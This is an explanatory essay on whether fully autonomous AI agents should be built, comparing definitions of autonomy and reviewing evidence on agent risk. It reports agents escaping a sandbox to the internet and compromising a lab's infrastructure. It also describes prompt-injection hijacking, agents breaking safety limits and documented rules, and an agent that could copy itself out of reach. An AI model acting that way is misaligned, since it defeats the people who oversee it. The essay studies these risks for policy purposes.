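# Should Fully Autonomous AI Agents Be Built at All?

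## AI agents, autonomy and the decision at issue

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model plans and uses tools to pursue a goal over several steps. A chatbot answers a question and stops, whereas an agent told to "fix the error on the checkout page" can search a firm's code, edit a file, run the tests, revise the edit if they fail, and then publish the repaired page. Companies began to market such systems at the end of 2024, and AI laboratories now use them for a large share of their programming.

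AI agents differ in how much they can do without a person. A semi-autonomous agent acts alone within set limits while a person keeps some effective control. Under a working definition that fits most of the debate, a fully autonomous agent can act outside limits set in advance, with no person able to approve, stop or reverse what it does. Researchers define the term differently, which matters to anyone drafting a rule. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argued that developers should build only semi-autonomous agents. Others think this gives up too much, or that nobody could enforce such a limit.

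### How an agent runs

Most current agents are built around a language model, a program that takes in text and writes text that plausibly continues it. On its own, the model cannot open a file or run a command. According to the documentation of Apache Magpie, an Apache Software Foundation project, a bare model can explain how to close an out-of-date bug report but cannot close one. To act, the model relies on a scaffold, the ordinary software around it that feeds it information, runs its tool calls and controls whether it continues. A tool call is text in an agreed format that names an action and its details, such as which file to open.

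In each turn of the loop, the scaffold sends the model the goal, a list of the available tools and a record of the work so far. The model replies with a proposed step, such as a request to open the file that draws the checkout page. The scaffold executes the request, adds the file's contents to the record and sends the longer record back to the model, which proposes another step. The loop ends when the model reports that the task is finished or when the scaffold stops it, for instance because the agent has spent its budget. *Agent Loop*, a guide for developers from Strands Agents, describes the same cycle of reasoning, choosing a tool and executing it. The programmer Simon Willison assumes that other programmers who say "agent" mean a model that uses tools "in a bounded loop" to reach a goal.

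The agent is "bounded" in the sense that the model only proposes actions, and they take effect only through software that a person wrote. That person can make the software refuse, wait or keep a copy. This is a safeguard as long as the list of tools is short and each tool does one known thing. It weakens once a tool lets the agent write and run new programs, because the scaffold then passes along programs whose effects its developer never listed. Mitchell and colleagues draw their line at this point. Below it, developers control which code the agent can reach and can, for example, block contact with outside parties, but above it the agent can cause breaches that developers did not foresee.

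### Where a person can stand

A person can step into this loop in four places.

The goal comes first. Someone writes an instruction that defines success, but it never spells out all the work, so the agent fills in the rest. For example, "Fix the checkout error" doesn't specify whether deleting the failing test counts as a fix.

Permissions determine which files an agent can read, which accounts it can use, how much it can spend and whether it can reach the internet. Someone sets them once, and they then apply even when nobody is monitoring the agent. Their weakness is that whoever sets them has to guess in advance which combinations of permitted acts could cause harm.

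Human oversight covers all the arrangements by which people monitor, approve, stop or reverse what a system does. Most people picture approval, in which the scaffold pauses until a person says yes. It can pause before every step or only before steps with consequences. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) relays an example from the AI company Anthropic, whose model Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. Approval is also demanding, because every request takes up someone's time, and a tired reviewer who clicks yes to everything provides only nominal oversight.

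Last, a person can stop the agent or reverse what it did. This depends on somebody noticing in time and on the action being reversible. For example, a firm can restore yesterday's version of a web page in minutes, but it cannot take back customer records once they have left the firm.

The points at which people can oversee an agent partly substitute for one another. A firm with tight permissions and a quick way to restore old versions can safely require fewer approvals, but a firm whose agent handles irreversible payments probably cannot. It is therefore better to ask a developer what the person at each point can see and still change than to ask whether there is a human in the loop.

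### What agents can do in late 2026

The usual measure of what AI agents can do is the 50% time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in hours of work for a human expert, that a model should complete half the time. It measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can safely run alone. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) said coding agents could reliably finish some tasks of about half an hour. By the looser 50% standard, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives METR's figure for the model Claude Mythos Preview as "at least" 16 hours, near the top of what METR's tests could then measure. METR introduced longer and more open-ended tasks in November, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal,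 2026) reports that the newest models finish tasks that take a person about a working week, with the length doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Models are weaker at work that requires judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff found none of the results useful, although the newest models are "borderline above the bar" on that kind of work, where models a year earlier were clearly below it.

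Agents do worse on work inside a company than on test tasks, which are tidy and have success criteria that a computer can check. The Rundown AI gives OpenAI's estimates for October 2026: without help, agents finished 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. In March the figures were 23% and 13%. Part of the rise may come from researchers learning what to delegate. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at an 80% success rate, time horizons estimated from METR's measure are 33 times longer than the horizon in OpenAI's internal data. Workplace figures deserve more weight than test scores in deciding whether to let agents work without human involvement. They suggest that agents are very useful but still can't finish most of the longer tasks without help.

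### The dispute

Mitchell and colleagues, who worked at the AI company Hugging Face, argue that risks to people grow as users cede control, and that an agent free to write and run any code could override the controls that remain. They cite a night in 1980 when computers falsely showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America, and bomber crews ran to their stations before people compared the separate warning systems and found the error. They think semi-autonomous agents offer a better balance of benefit and risk, and they see "no clear benefit" in full autonomy. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) also opposes it. The findings of a United Nations panel of 40 experts, summarised in UN News' *‘The science is here’*, support their case. The panel reported in July 2026 that there is no scientific guarantee that agents will not violate instructions, and that reliable methods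 for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. The argument against full autonomy can hold even if catastrophe is unlikely, provided the possible harm is very large and the extra benefit is small.

Those who favour building fully autonomous agents deny that the extra benefit is small. OpenAI is working towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and its *Research acceleration* (2026) argues that such a system could make advanced AI cheaper for everyone, help solve alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend) and build defences against dangerous agents. OpenAI wants this researcher to work under human supervision, so it is arguing for a great deal of autonomy, but not unlimited autonomy. However, the more an agent produces, the more work it takes to supervise. The Rundown AI reports that by October OpenAI's agents were doing 5.7 eight-hour workdays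 of work per researcher per day, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes human code review as the new constraint on work at Anthropic. Some people go further than OpenAI, and Mitchell and colleagues fairly report their views that human judgement is itself a source of error and irrationality, and that a fully autonomous general intelligence might help with climate change or hunger. Another argument is that a ban might bind only the people careful enough to obey it, because the loop is simple software that anyone with the hardware can run around an open-weight model (one whose parameters are public).

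### Three questions in one

"Should fully autonomous agents be built?" runs together three decisions that fall to different people.

Developers face the question of whether to build a system before any customer is involved. A system can do harm even if it has not left the laboratory. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure, and it paused one form of training on its latest models for two weeks while it tightened controls.

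Whether to deploy an agent depends on the setting. The same agent may be fine to run on a copy of a website that no customer sees but reckless to put in charge of the payments system. The firm that buys the agent usually decides, and it knows less about the model than the developer does but more about what could go wrong in its own operations.

Whether to forbid others from building fully autonomous agents is a question for governments, or for companies acting together. A ban needs much more than a good argument against building: a definition that inspectors can apply, a way to detect breaches, somebody with the power to act on them, and a reason for overriding people who weigh the risks differently. A developer may refuse to build such agents and still think a ban useless, or may favour a ban but keep building until one arrives because it thinks stopping alone would change little.

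Public statements are easier to understand when the three questions are kept separate. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. These proposals answer two of the questions, and a company could act on the first immediately. The Decoder quotes Anthropic as wanting the world "to have the option to slow or temporarily pause" the development of the most advanced AI, which doesn't commit anyone to pausing. Mitchell and colleagues, despite their firm title, mostly answer the question about building. They recommend clear levels of autonomy, dependable ways to override a system and better methods of verifying that agents stay within their limits, but they do not set out a legal ban.

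### A firm that might remove its reviewers

An invented case makes the trade-offs easier to follow. Its figures are also invented, and they stay the same from one argument to the next.

A firm runs an agent that writes, tests and deploys changes to the firm's software. The agent makes 500 changes a week, each taking about 50 steps. Of these changes, 2% contain a harmful fault, meaning one that would hurt the firm, its customers or somebody else if it went live. A person now reviews each change before the agent may deploy it. Each review takes 30 minutes at $100 an hour and catches 70% of the harmful faults. The firm is considering removing this approval step.

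| Per week | With human approval | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | 500 | 500 |
| Changes with a harmful fault | 10 | 10 |
| Faults caught before deployment | 7 | 0 |
| Faults that go live | 3 | 10 |
| Hours of review | 250 | 0 |
| Cost of review | $25,000 | $0 |

The firm would save $25,000 a week, or $1.3 million a year, but seven more harmful faults a week would reach its software's users. Whether the savings justify this depends on how serious the faults are, which the table doesn't show. Most might cause an hour of annoyance, but one might expose every customer's address. The table is also based on the assumption that reviewers catch serious and trivial faults equally often, when they could catch serious ones more often or less often.

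Present practice also falls far short of full control. Three harmful faults already get through each week. A reviewer has half an hour to check a change that took the agent 50 steps, or 36 seconds per step, so the reviewer judges the finished change and trusts most of the steps that led to it. Six reviewers working 40 hours a week can check 480 changes, 20 fewer than the agent produces. A faster agent would not increase those 480 changes a week, which are the firm's review throughput, the amount of agent work that the available people can check properly in a given time.

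Removing the approval step would eliminate one of the four points at which a person can control the agent. The firm would still write the goals and set the permissions, and its engineers could still halt the agent or restore an earlier version of the software. Under the working definition, the agent would therefore remain semi-autonomous, provided that it cannot bypass its permissions and somebody is watching closely enough to halt it. It would become fully autonomous if it could also bypass its permissions and nobody could any longer halt it or undo what it had deployed.

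## Deciding what counts as a fully autonomous agent

The leading definitions of a fully autonomous agent conflict even when applied to products already on sale. One measures autonomy by what the model controls inside the program, another by who sets the goals, and a third by what the user does while the agent runs.

### What the model controls

Mitchell and colleagues use five levels. At each step up, the model decides more of what the program does and people decide less.

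| Level | What the model decides | What people still control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about the program's flow | Everything |
| Router | Which path the program takes | How each function works |
| Tool call | Which tool to run, and with what inputs | What the program does, but not how |
| Multi-step agent | Which step comes next and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
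| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to create and execute | Nothing |

A customer-service program is a router if the model only decides whether a message goes to billing or to technical support. A system is a multi-step agent if it works through a loop with a fixed list of tools. At the top level, a fully autonomous agent, the model writes its own program, which is then run.

The paper's text is worded more narrowly than its table. It opposes systems that write and execute their own code "beyond predefined constraints". That phrase could mean code that no developer wrote in advance, in which case it adds nothing to the table. Or it could mean code whose effects go past limits that somebody set, in which case an agent that writes code in a sealed environment isn't fully autonomous.

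The choice of definition matters because the top row of the table, read literally, covers ordinary coding agents. To check a repair, such an agent writes a short script, runs it and reads the result. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, asks by default for approval before it runs a command or changes a file, but the table doesn't take that approval into account. If the table is the definition, fully autonomous agents already exist, and following the call not to develop them would now mean withdrawing tools that programmers use every day. The call is still relevant if the words about constraints are the definition, but somebody has to say what counts as a constraint.

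The narrower reading fits the rest of the paper better, because the case for semi-autonomous systems and verified limits would make little sense if writing code were itself the problem. The paper is inconsistent, though, as its discussion of security treats the ability to create and run new code as enough to make an agent fully autonomous. A law that copied the table would ban too much. It would also leave out an agent with ten fixed tools, one of which sends money, because that agent is one level lower in the table, even though it could empty a bank account.

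### Who sets the goals

In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, Adewumi and colleagues use three levels of autonomy from Zeigler's *High autonomy systems* (1990), a review of control engineering and AI. A system at level 1 achieves the objectives it receives. At level 2 it can also adapt to changes in its environment, and at level 3 it can develop its own objectives. Adewumi and colleagues call an AI system fully autonomous if it is at level 3 and lacks responsible human oversight. The invented firm's coding agent would be at level 2, because it adjusts if a colleague's change to a shared file makes a test fail, but a person still gives it the task.

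This definition excludes nearly all present products. It even excludes autonomous weapons at level 2 without responsible oversight, which Adewumi and colleagues think are already enough for an existential threat. They also use the term inconsistently, at one point calling human oversight "essential for fully autonomous AI", which by their definition lacks it. They leave the form of oversight to developers, case by case, which is reasonable engineering advice but gives inspectors no standard to check against.

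Standards bodies also disagree about goals. The international ISO/IEC standard *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) reserves "autonomous" for a system that can change its goal or its intended domain of use without outside control. It defines an AI agent as only "automated". *Autonomous systems*, a glossary entry from the German research institute bidt, points out that this definition of autonomy contradicts several others. One of these, from the US standards agency NIST, describes an autonomous vehicle or robot as pursuing goals that its human operators or another system assign. A company could therefore advertise an agent as autonomous and truthfully tell a regulator that it isn't autonomous under the ISO/IEC definition.

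### What the user does

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang treat autonomy as a design choice about how far developers intend an agent to run without its user. They define five levels by the user's role. An *operator* plans the work and calls on the agent for help. A *collaborator* shares the planning and the work, and can take over the agent's part at any time. A *consultant* gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads. An *approver* hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs approval for a consequential action. An *observer* can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

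Even at the top of this scale, a person can stop the agent. Feng and colleagues think the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases, but that careful development may be justified in a closed environment, and they don't propose a ban. They also distinguish autonomy from power. An agent with many tools is less autonomous if it keeps asking for feedback, while one that can use only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised is highly autonomous and would fall under a ban on level 5.

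Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, applied the user-role scale to 30 prominent products, using public documentation up to the end of 2025. Agents that operate a web browser ran at levels 4 to 5, where the user has little chance to step in. Command-line coding agents asked for confirmation before sensitive operations such as editing files. The two scales therefore rank these agents in nearly opposite order. The coding agent is at the top of Mitchell and colleagues' table, even though a person approves its steps. A browser agent that only clicks and types is near the top of the user-role scale but counts only as a multi-step agent in the table. A single product can also span several levels. ChatGPT Agent ranges from answering questions at level 1 to acting on websites at level 4, in the same window.

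Feng and colleagues also leave a loophole. They count an AI system as a possible "user" because agents often call on other agents, so an agent that sends every approval request to a second model has an approver even though no person is involved.

Their proposed test, an "assisted evaluation", has a different weakness because it measures competence at least as much as control. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and a standby user then gives more and more help until it passes. The agent's level depends on how much help it needed, so an agent that fails half its tasks would not earn level 5, even if its developer had given users no way to correct it.

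Other scales define full autonomy differently. In *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a "fully autonomous" medical agent still refers exceptional cases to a human. *Data Agents* (2026) reserves full autonomy for systems that invent new methods, which is a measure of ability. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) places agents that send email and run commands at level 2 on a scale from 0 to 5, because they could not reliably recognise when to hand a task back. On that scale, knowing when to ask for help makes an agent more autonomous. A law against "level 5 agents" would therefore need to specify which scale it uses.

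### Three agents and their verdicts

Three versions of the firm's agent show how far apart the definitions are.

The *sandboxed agent* writes and tests the firm's 500 weekly changes in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment with no internet access. A person approves each change, and separate software then deploys it.

The *connected agent* does the same work with open internet access and its own credentials (passwords and digital keys), and it deploys without asking permission. Engineers can halt it on the firm's machines, but it could use the credentials to rent a server elsewhere and start a second copy of itself there.

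The *self-directed agent* receives no assignments. It reads the firm's records, picks its own projects and writes software for them, all inside the sandbox. Engineers read its logs and can switch it off.

| Test for "fully autonomous" | Sandboxed agent | Connected agent | Self-directed agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creates and executes new code | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does so beyond predefined constraints | No | Yes | No |
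| Develops its own objectives without responsible human oversight | No | No | Only if logs and a switch fall short of responsible oversight |
| Leaves the user only an observer's role | No | Yes | Yes |
| Working definition: can act outside set limits, and no person can approve, stop or reverse what it does | No | Yes, if nobody could halt the second copy | No |

All three agents get the same result on the code-writing test. The connected agent, probably the most dangerous of them, is not fully autonomous under the test of objectives, because a person still writes its instructions. The connected and self-directed agents get the same result on the user-role test, although the self-directed agent is the only one of the two that engineers can certainly switch off. Neither agent fits this test well. Level 5, the top of the scale, includes a switch that ends all of the agent's activity, so the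 connected agent may lie above it. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, but nobody makes one for the self-directed agent.

The wording about constraints and the working definition classify these cases the same way. They would differ on an agent that broke its constraints while an engineer was watching and could halt it, because a person would still have control.

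### Which line an inspector could check

The candidates for a line that an inspector could check are constraints, goals and the ability to stop the agent.

Constraints are the easiest to inspect. An inspector can list the agent's tools, see what each credential opens, try to reach an outside address from the sandbox and try to exceed the spending cap. This works only if the constraints exclude something. "The agent may do whatever the firm may lawfully do" is a limit set in advance, but it is too broad to be useful. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives a more usable limit, under which an agent takes consequential actions alone only within a "bounded authority envelope". Even at the highest level of the paper's scale, where an agent delegates to others, it can pass on only bounded authority.

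However, users can change an agent's constraints after it has been inspected. Anthropic offers Claude Code users a sandbox, but also a setting that disables every permission prompt, though it calls that setting unsafe in most situations. The same product can therefore count as fully autonomous or not, depending on how a customer configures it. Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", which would partly address this problem. An outside body would certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may run with a particular model, set of tools and environment, and the developer would have to renew the certificate whenever any of these changed.

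Constraints can also fail. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts how OpenAI agents under test broke out of their sandbox in July 2026 and reached the open internet. An inspection can show that a barrier exists and has held so far, but it can't prove that the barrier will keep holding.

Goals are much harder to check, because agents form intermediate goals all the time. If the firm's agent is told to fix the checkout page and decides to rewrite the payment library, that could be an objective of its own or a step towards the assigned one. Staufer and colleagues give "make money" as an example of a high-level objective. A company that typed only those two words would have set the goal but left almost every decision to the agent. An inspector can use records to find out who typed an instruction, but not where the person's plan ended and the agent's began. When an agent strays, the inspector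 may not be able to tell a new goal from a mistake.

The ability to stop an agent is something an inspector can test by ordering a stop in the middle of a job and looking for anything that is still running. The law already has a version of this requirement. The EU's AI Act says that people must be able to interrupt high-risk systems through a "stop" button or a similar procedure. Among the 30 products in the index, 20 documented a way to pause or stop the agent, while four that run autonomously documented none. (Their developers may have built one without describing it.)

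Perez argues that a stop requires more than a button. Somebody also needs the authority to press it and evidence that justifies doing so, and the rules must settle whose judgement of that evidence counts. Agents are harder still to stop because their work may be spread across models, cloud services and other companies' tools, so stopping it in one place can leave it running in another. Perez's simplest example is an escalator accident at a Massachusetts station in February 2026. Riders passed a man caught in the escalator for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked, working stop button beside them, and he later died. A drill with alert staff and an agent that doesn't resist shows little about whether people would use a stop in a real emergency, though an agent that fails even the drill has plainly failed the test.

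### Why the working definition combines two tests

The working definition uses both a test of limits and a test of human control because either alone would include too many agents. An agent in a secure sandbox can do little outside it, even if nobody is watching, and an agent with wide powers is less worrying while an engineer can halt it and undo its work. Trouble arises when an agent has wide powers and nobody can stop it or reverse its actions. The definition also specifies that a *person* must have control, so approval by another AI doesn't count. It leaves out the agent's goals because nobody can check them reliably.

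The word "can" in the definition covers both what an agent is able to do and what its owner allows. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) distinguishes the two and places advanced coding agents at the fourth of five capability levels, regardless of their permissions. Both matter here because written limits don't constrain a model that can break out of its sandbox, and limits that held for one model may not hold for its successor.

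bidt raises an objection to a European definition of autonomous machinery that applies here too. Under that definition, a machine stops being "autonomous" when one of its essential safety functions fails, and it would be more natural to say that it stops being safe. Likewise, under the working definition, removing an off-switch can make an agent fully autonomous although nothing in the model has changed. That is awkward as a description of a machine. It suits this dispute, though, because the argument is about human control, and control depends on the arrangements around a model as well as on the model. The price is that a developer can't guarantee on its own which side of the line its product will be on once customers have it.

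A semi-autonomous agent can still be unsafe. If the firm removed the approval step, its agent would still count as semi-autonomous, but ten harmful faults a week would go live. Some dangers may call for limits on specific capabilities, such as self-copying, however autonomous the agent is overall.

The definition would also be hard to use as a legal test, because a regulator could hardly prove that no person anywhere is able to stop an agent. Putting the burden of proof on whoever builds or runs the agent would be more practical. They would have to show the inspector the agent's written limits, the results of attempts to break them, and a drill in which a named person halts every copy and undoes the agent's changes. If they couldn't, the agent would count as fully autonomous. Coding agents that run in a sound sandbox or wait for approval could probably pass. The connected agent would fail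 until the firm narrowed its credentials so that it couldn't start a copy out of reach.

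## Testing the claim that every step of autonomy adds risk

Mitchell and colleagues base their case against full autonomy on the general claim that the more control people cede to an agent, the more risks arise. If that holds at every level, full autonomy is the riskiest arrangement. Before companies began to market AI agents, *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan and colleagues, 2023) had already pointed to an urgent need to anticipate such risks, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge. Mitchell and colleagues added an analysis that takes one human value at a time.

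### Fourteen values and three patterns

They collected statements from industry surveys, case studies of deployed systems and news articles about what agents are, what they can do and what good or harm they cause. They picked out the recurring selling points and settled on 14 values for which this material described a benefit, a risk or both. They then asked how moving a system up their five levels of autonomy affects each value.

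They describe three patterns. An *inherent* risk comes from the underlying model and exists at every level of autonomy. An *amplified* risk grows with autonomy. In a *countervailing* relationship, more autonomy brings both risks and opportunities. Seven of the values combine an inherent risk with one of the other patterns.

| Effect of more autonomy | Values |
|---|---|
| Risk rises | Accuracy, consistency, flexibility, humanlikeness, privacy, safety, security, trust, truthfulness |
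| Cuts both ways | Assistiveness, efficiency, equity, relevance, sustainability |

The nine-to-five score is less reliable than it looks. The longer table in the paper's appendix moves equity to the first group and humanlikeness to the second, which leaves the totals unchanged. Flexibility counts only as a rising risk, even though, according to the same passage, systems may become more flexible at higher levels, which users would presumably welcome.

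### How one failure feeds the next

The mechanisms are more persuasive than the marks. In the case of accuracy, language models produce false statements that look correct. Someone who reads a chatbot's answer may spot the mistake, but an agent chooses its next tool based on the mistake, and later steps build on the result. The invented firm's agent might misread what a database column means, write code based on that misreading, and then write tests that repeat it, so every test passes even though the code is wrong.

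Agents put privacy at risk because they need personal data to be useful. A calendar, a contact list and a message history each reveal a little, but an agent with access to all three can leak them all at once. Agents also create a security risk because an outsider can hijack one with instructions hidden in something it reads. The damage then depends on what the agent has permission to do.

Autonomy makes safety harder to reason about because steps that are harmless on their own can combine into something harmful. People write guardrails for the processes they foresee, but an agent keeps creating new processes. An agent that operates a screen the way a person does can also delete files or spend money without setting off any alarm.

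Misplaced trust makes the other failures worse. A person who has seen an agent get fifty things right may not check the next one, so a system that is usually correct can do more damage than an obviously unreliable one. Mitchell and colleagues describe how the harm can then grow when a hijacked agent sends out confidential information and the attacker uses it to ruin the user's reputation or finances and to find further targets.

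None of this requires a malicious agent, or even a very capable one. But privacy and security depend at least as much on what an agent can access as on how autonomous it is, since even a fully autonomous agent can't leak passwords it doesn't have.

The paper dates its closing example, a false report of more than 2,000 Soviet missiles, to 1980, but the article in the footnote is about a scare in 1979. The American warning system had a serious false alarm in each of those years, so the paper may have confused the two. Whichever year is right, the computers could only issue a warning, which people then checked. The example is a good reason to have a person with a second source of information check a warning before anyone takes an irreversible step, but it doesn't show how risk changes from one level of autonomy to the next.

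### The arithmetic of compounding

Much of the argument depends on errors that accumulate over many steps. At the invented firm, 2% of changes contain a harmful fault and each change takes about 50 steps, which implies a reliability of about 99.96% per step (0.9996^50 ≈ 0.98). If the firm gives the agent jobs ten times as long at the same reliability, about 18% of them go wrong (0.9996^500 ≈ 0.82). If a reviewer checks the work every 50 steps and catches 70% of the faults, about 0.6% of the 50-step blocks still contain a fault, and so do about 6% of the 500-step jobs.

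| Length of job | Human review | Jobs that end with a harmful fault |
|---|---|---|
| 50 steps | None | 2% |
| 50 steps | Once, at the end | 0.6% |
| 500 steps | None | 18% |
| 500 steps | Every 50 steps | 6% |

The risk per job rises from 2% to 18% because the jobs are ten times as big. Fifty jobs of 500 steps contain the same 25,000 steps a week as the firm's 500 changes, and the expected number of harmful faults is ten either way. On these assumptions, longer jobs don't make the agent more dangerous per unit of work. The timing of the review doesn't matter either, provided that the reviewer still catches 70% of the faults in a piece of work ten times as large, which seems optimistic. A single review after step 500 would then also leave a risk of about 6%.

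These results assume that each step has the same chance of going wrong whatever happened before it, and that only the reviewer repairs faults. With real agents, an early mistake can cause later ones, which makes an early check more valuable than a late one. But agents also sometimes fix their own mistakes. If the firm's agent repaired half of the faults it now leaves behind, the figure for 500 unreviewed steps would fall from 18% to about 10%.

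### What happens to agents on long tasks

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on both effects. It covers 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science, in which human annotators had marked the first mistake. Errors tended to follow other errors. In software engineering, 40.4% of the steps after a wrong step were also wrong, compared with 3.0% of those after a correct step. After a first mistake, the agents solved the task in only 30.5% of runs. Among the failed runs in software engineering and computer use, 84% ended on a step that looked correct, so a reviewer who checked only the last step could miss the failure.

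Recovery depended more on feedback from the environment than on the agent noticing its own mistakes. Software agents overlooked most of their mistakes but solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests exposed the errors. Agents that operated a computer usually noticed their mistakes but succeeded only 19% of the time. The invented firm can't assume the 72% success rate, because its 2% counts faults that remain after the agent has run its tests. It would need some new kind of feedback to reduce them.

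Other studies also find that success falls as tasks get longer, but they differ on the pattern. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), which covers 23,392 attempts by ten models, average success fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, then stayed about level on very long ones. One model succeeded on 22% of long tasks, compared with the 33% expected if steps failed independently. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), Mittal found that the plain compounding formula fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, but the tasks were artificial and many of the models were small or old. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes a simulated vending-machine business in which capable models made a profit in most runs but occasionally fell into a "meltdown" from which they rarely recovered. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models made more errors after seeing their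 own earlier ones, but versions that reason before they answer did not.

Researchers have also used METR's time-horizon data to test whether the risk of failure per unit of work rises or falls during a task. Toby Ord suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that it stays constant, like a radioactive atom's risk of decay. He withdrew the idea in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) because a new analysis by Gus Hamilton indicated that the risk falls. Zhao then proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) that such data cannot settle the question. If the risk is constant within each task but some tasks are riskier than others, the successes come increasingly from the safer tasks as length increases, so the risk appears to fall.

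Ord points out that two curves which fit METR's data about equally well differ by a factor of 20 in their estimates of how long a task agents can complete 99% of the time. A firm that needs 98% or 99% reliability therefore can't infer its risk from a published time horizon and has to measure failures in its own work.

AI systems can succeed at long tasks. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, with 20 disks and just over a million moves. The system made separate model calls for each move, sampling answers until one led every rival by a set number of votes. It discarded answers with warning signs such as a broken format. If a model picks the right move 99% of the time and its errors are independent, requiring a three-vote lead reduces the chance of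 a wrong move to about one in a million.

No person checked those moves, so errors can be kept from compounding even without human review. But the system had very little freedom. Its developers fixed the division into steps, each call had one tiny job, and every move had a single right answer. Voting also increases errors when the wrong answer is the more likely one. The compounding argument is about long unattended runs, so the claim that a wider choice of actions adds risk needs separate evidence.

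### Harm measured against autonomy

A direct test would need figures for harm per deployment at each level of autonomy, which nobody has. The closest attempt is *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which sorts incident records by the agent's level of autonomy and by whether an outcome was realized or only shown to be possible. In its main dataset, the share of realized outcomes works out at 8% for assistants, 8% for agents that needed approval, 24% for semi-autonomous agents and 54% for fully autonomous ones.

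Most of the records about assistants are flaws that researchers disclosed responsibly, usually before anything had happened, so the pattern is weaker support for Mitchell and colleagues than it looks. In a separate check on the full catalogue, the registry gave every group the same mix of report types. The shares became 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, and the steady rise disappeared. The registry warns that some categories hold only one or two records, so this doesn't show that autonomy is harmless either.

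Other work has the same gap. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) codes 695 incidents by level of autonomy but draws no conclusion from the counts, which reflect what people report. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) predicts that more automation brings more harm but leaves the test to future work, which would need more than 500 incidents and a count of the deployments they came from. Laboratory tests can't yet substitute for such data. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran twelve models on four safety benchmarks and found no evidence that the benchmarks ranked the models alike. None of the 40 benchmarks they catalogued was built mainly to test how errors cascade.

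Controlled experiments say more, because they change one ingredient at a time:

- **Available actions.** Across the 1,200 runs in *The Missing Boundary* (2026), agents never lost control when no unsafe action was available to them. They seldom did when one was available but their limits were intact. Most of the failures came when the limits had degraded as well.
- **Forgotten limits.** Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 broke a safety limit set many turns earlier in 11.5% of cases, with no attacker involved.
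- **Persistence and attention.** Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, gave agents tasks that they could not finish without breaking a documented rule. Greater persistence doubled the violation rate, from 29.2% to 58.3%. A user who engaged critically lowered it, but it stayed high if the user was silent or simply trusting.

Autonomy often comes with access to harmful actions, fading instructions and inattentive users, but a firm can change each of these without changing an agent's level of autonomy. The evidence so far is more consistent with the claim that removing effective limits adds risk than with the claim that every step of autonomy does.

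### Why the last step needs a separate argument

Suppose the risk does rise at every level. It still wouldn't follow that the last level is unacceptable.

The 14 marks are judgements, and Mitchell and colleagues give no scoring rule and don't test whether other readers would assign the same ones. Counting the marks also can't show whether the risks outweigh the benefits, because nine small risks might not outweigh one large benefit, and one catastrophic risk could outweigh everything else. Mitchell and colleagues seem to accept this, since they single out safety as the gravest concern.

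Mitchell and colleagues' statement that full autonomy has "no clear benefit" is also hard to reconcile with their analysis. They say that five of the values may gain from more autonomy, and their appendix lists benefits at the top level, including possible breakthroughs on environmental problems. The statement makes sense if it means that agents just below full autonomy already deliver nearly all of these gains. That may well be true of the invented firm, whose agent writes the same code with or without approval. But Mitchell and colleagues don't show it, and their opponents would reply that the last step to full autonomy makes agents faster.

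A rising trend in risk also doesn't show where to stop. The risk of driving rises with speed, and people still drive. The same trend would count against moving from a router to a tool-calling agent, a step Mitchell and colleagues accept. They need a reason to treat the last step differently, and theirs is that people can still correct what goes wrong below the top level, while an agent at the top may be able to override their controls. This is by far the best part of their case, and it depends only on whether agents can and do escape control, not on the 14 values.

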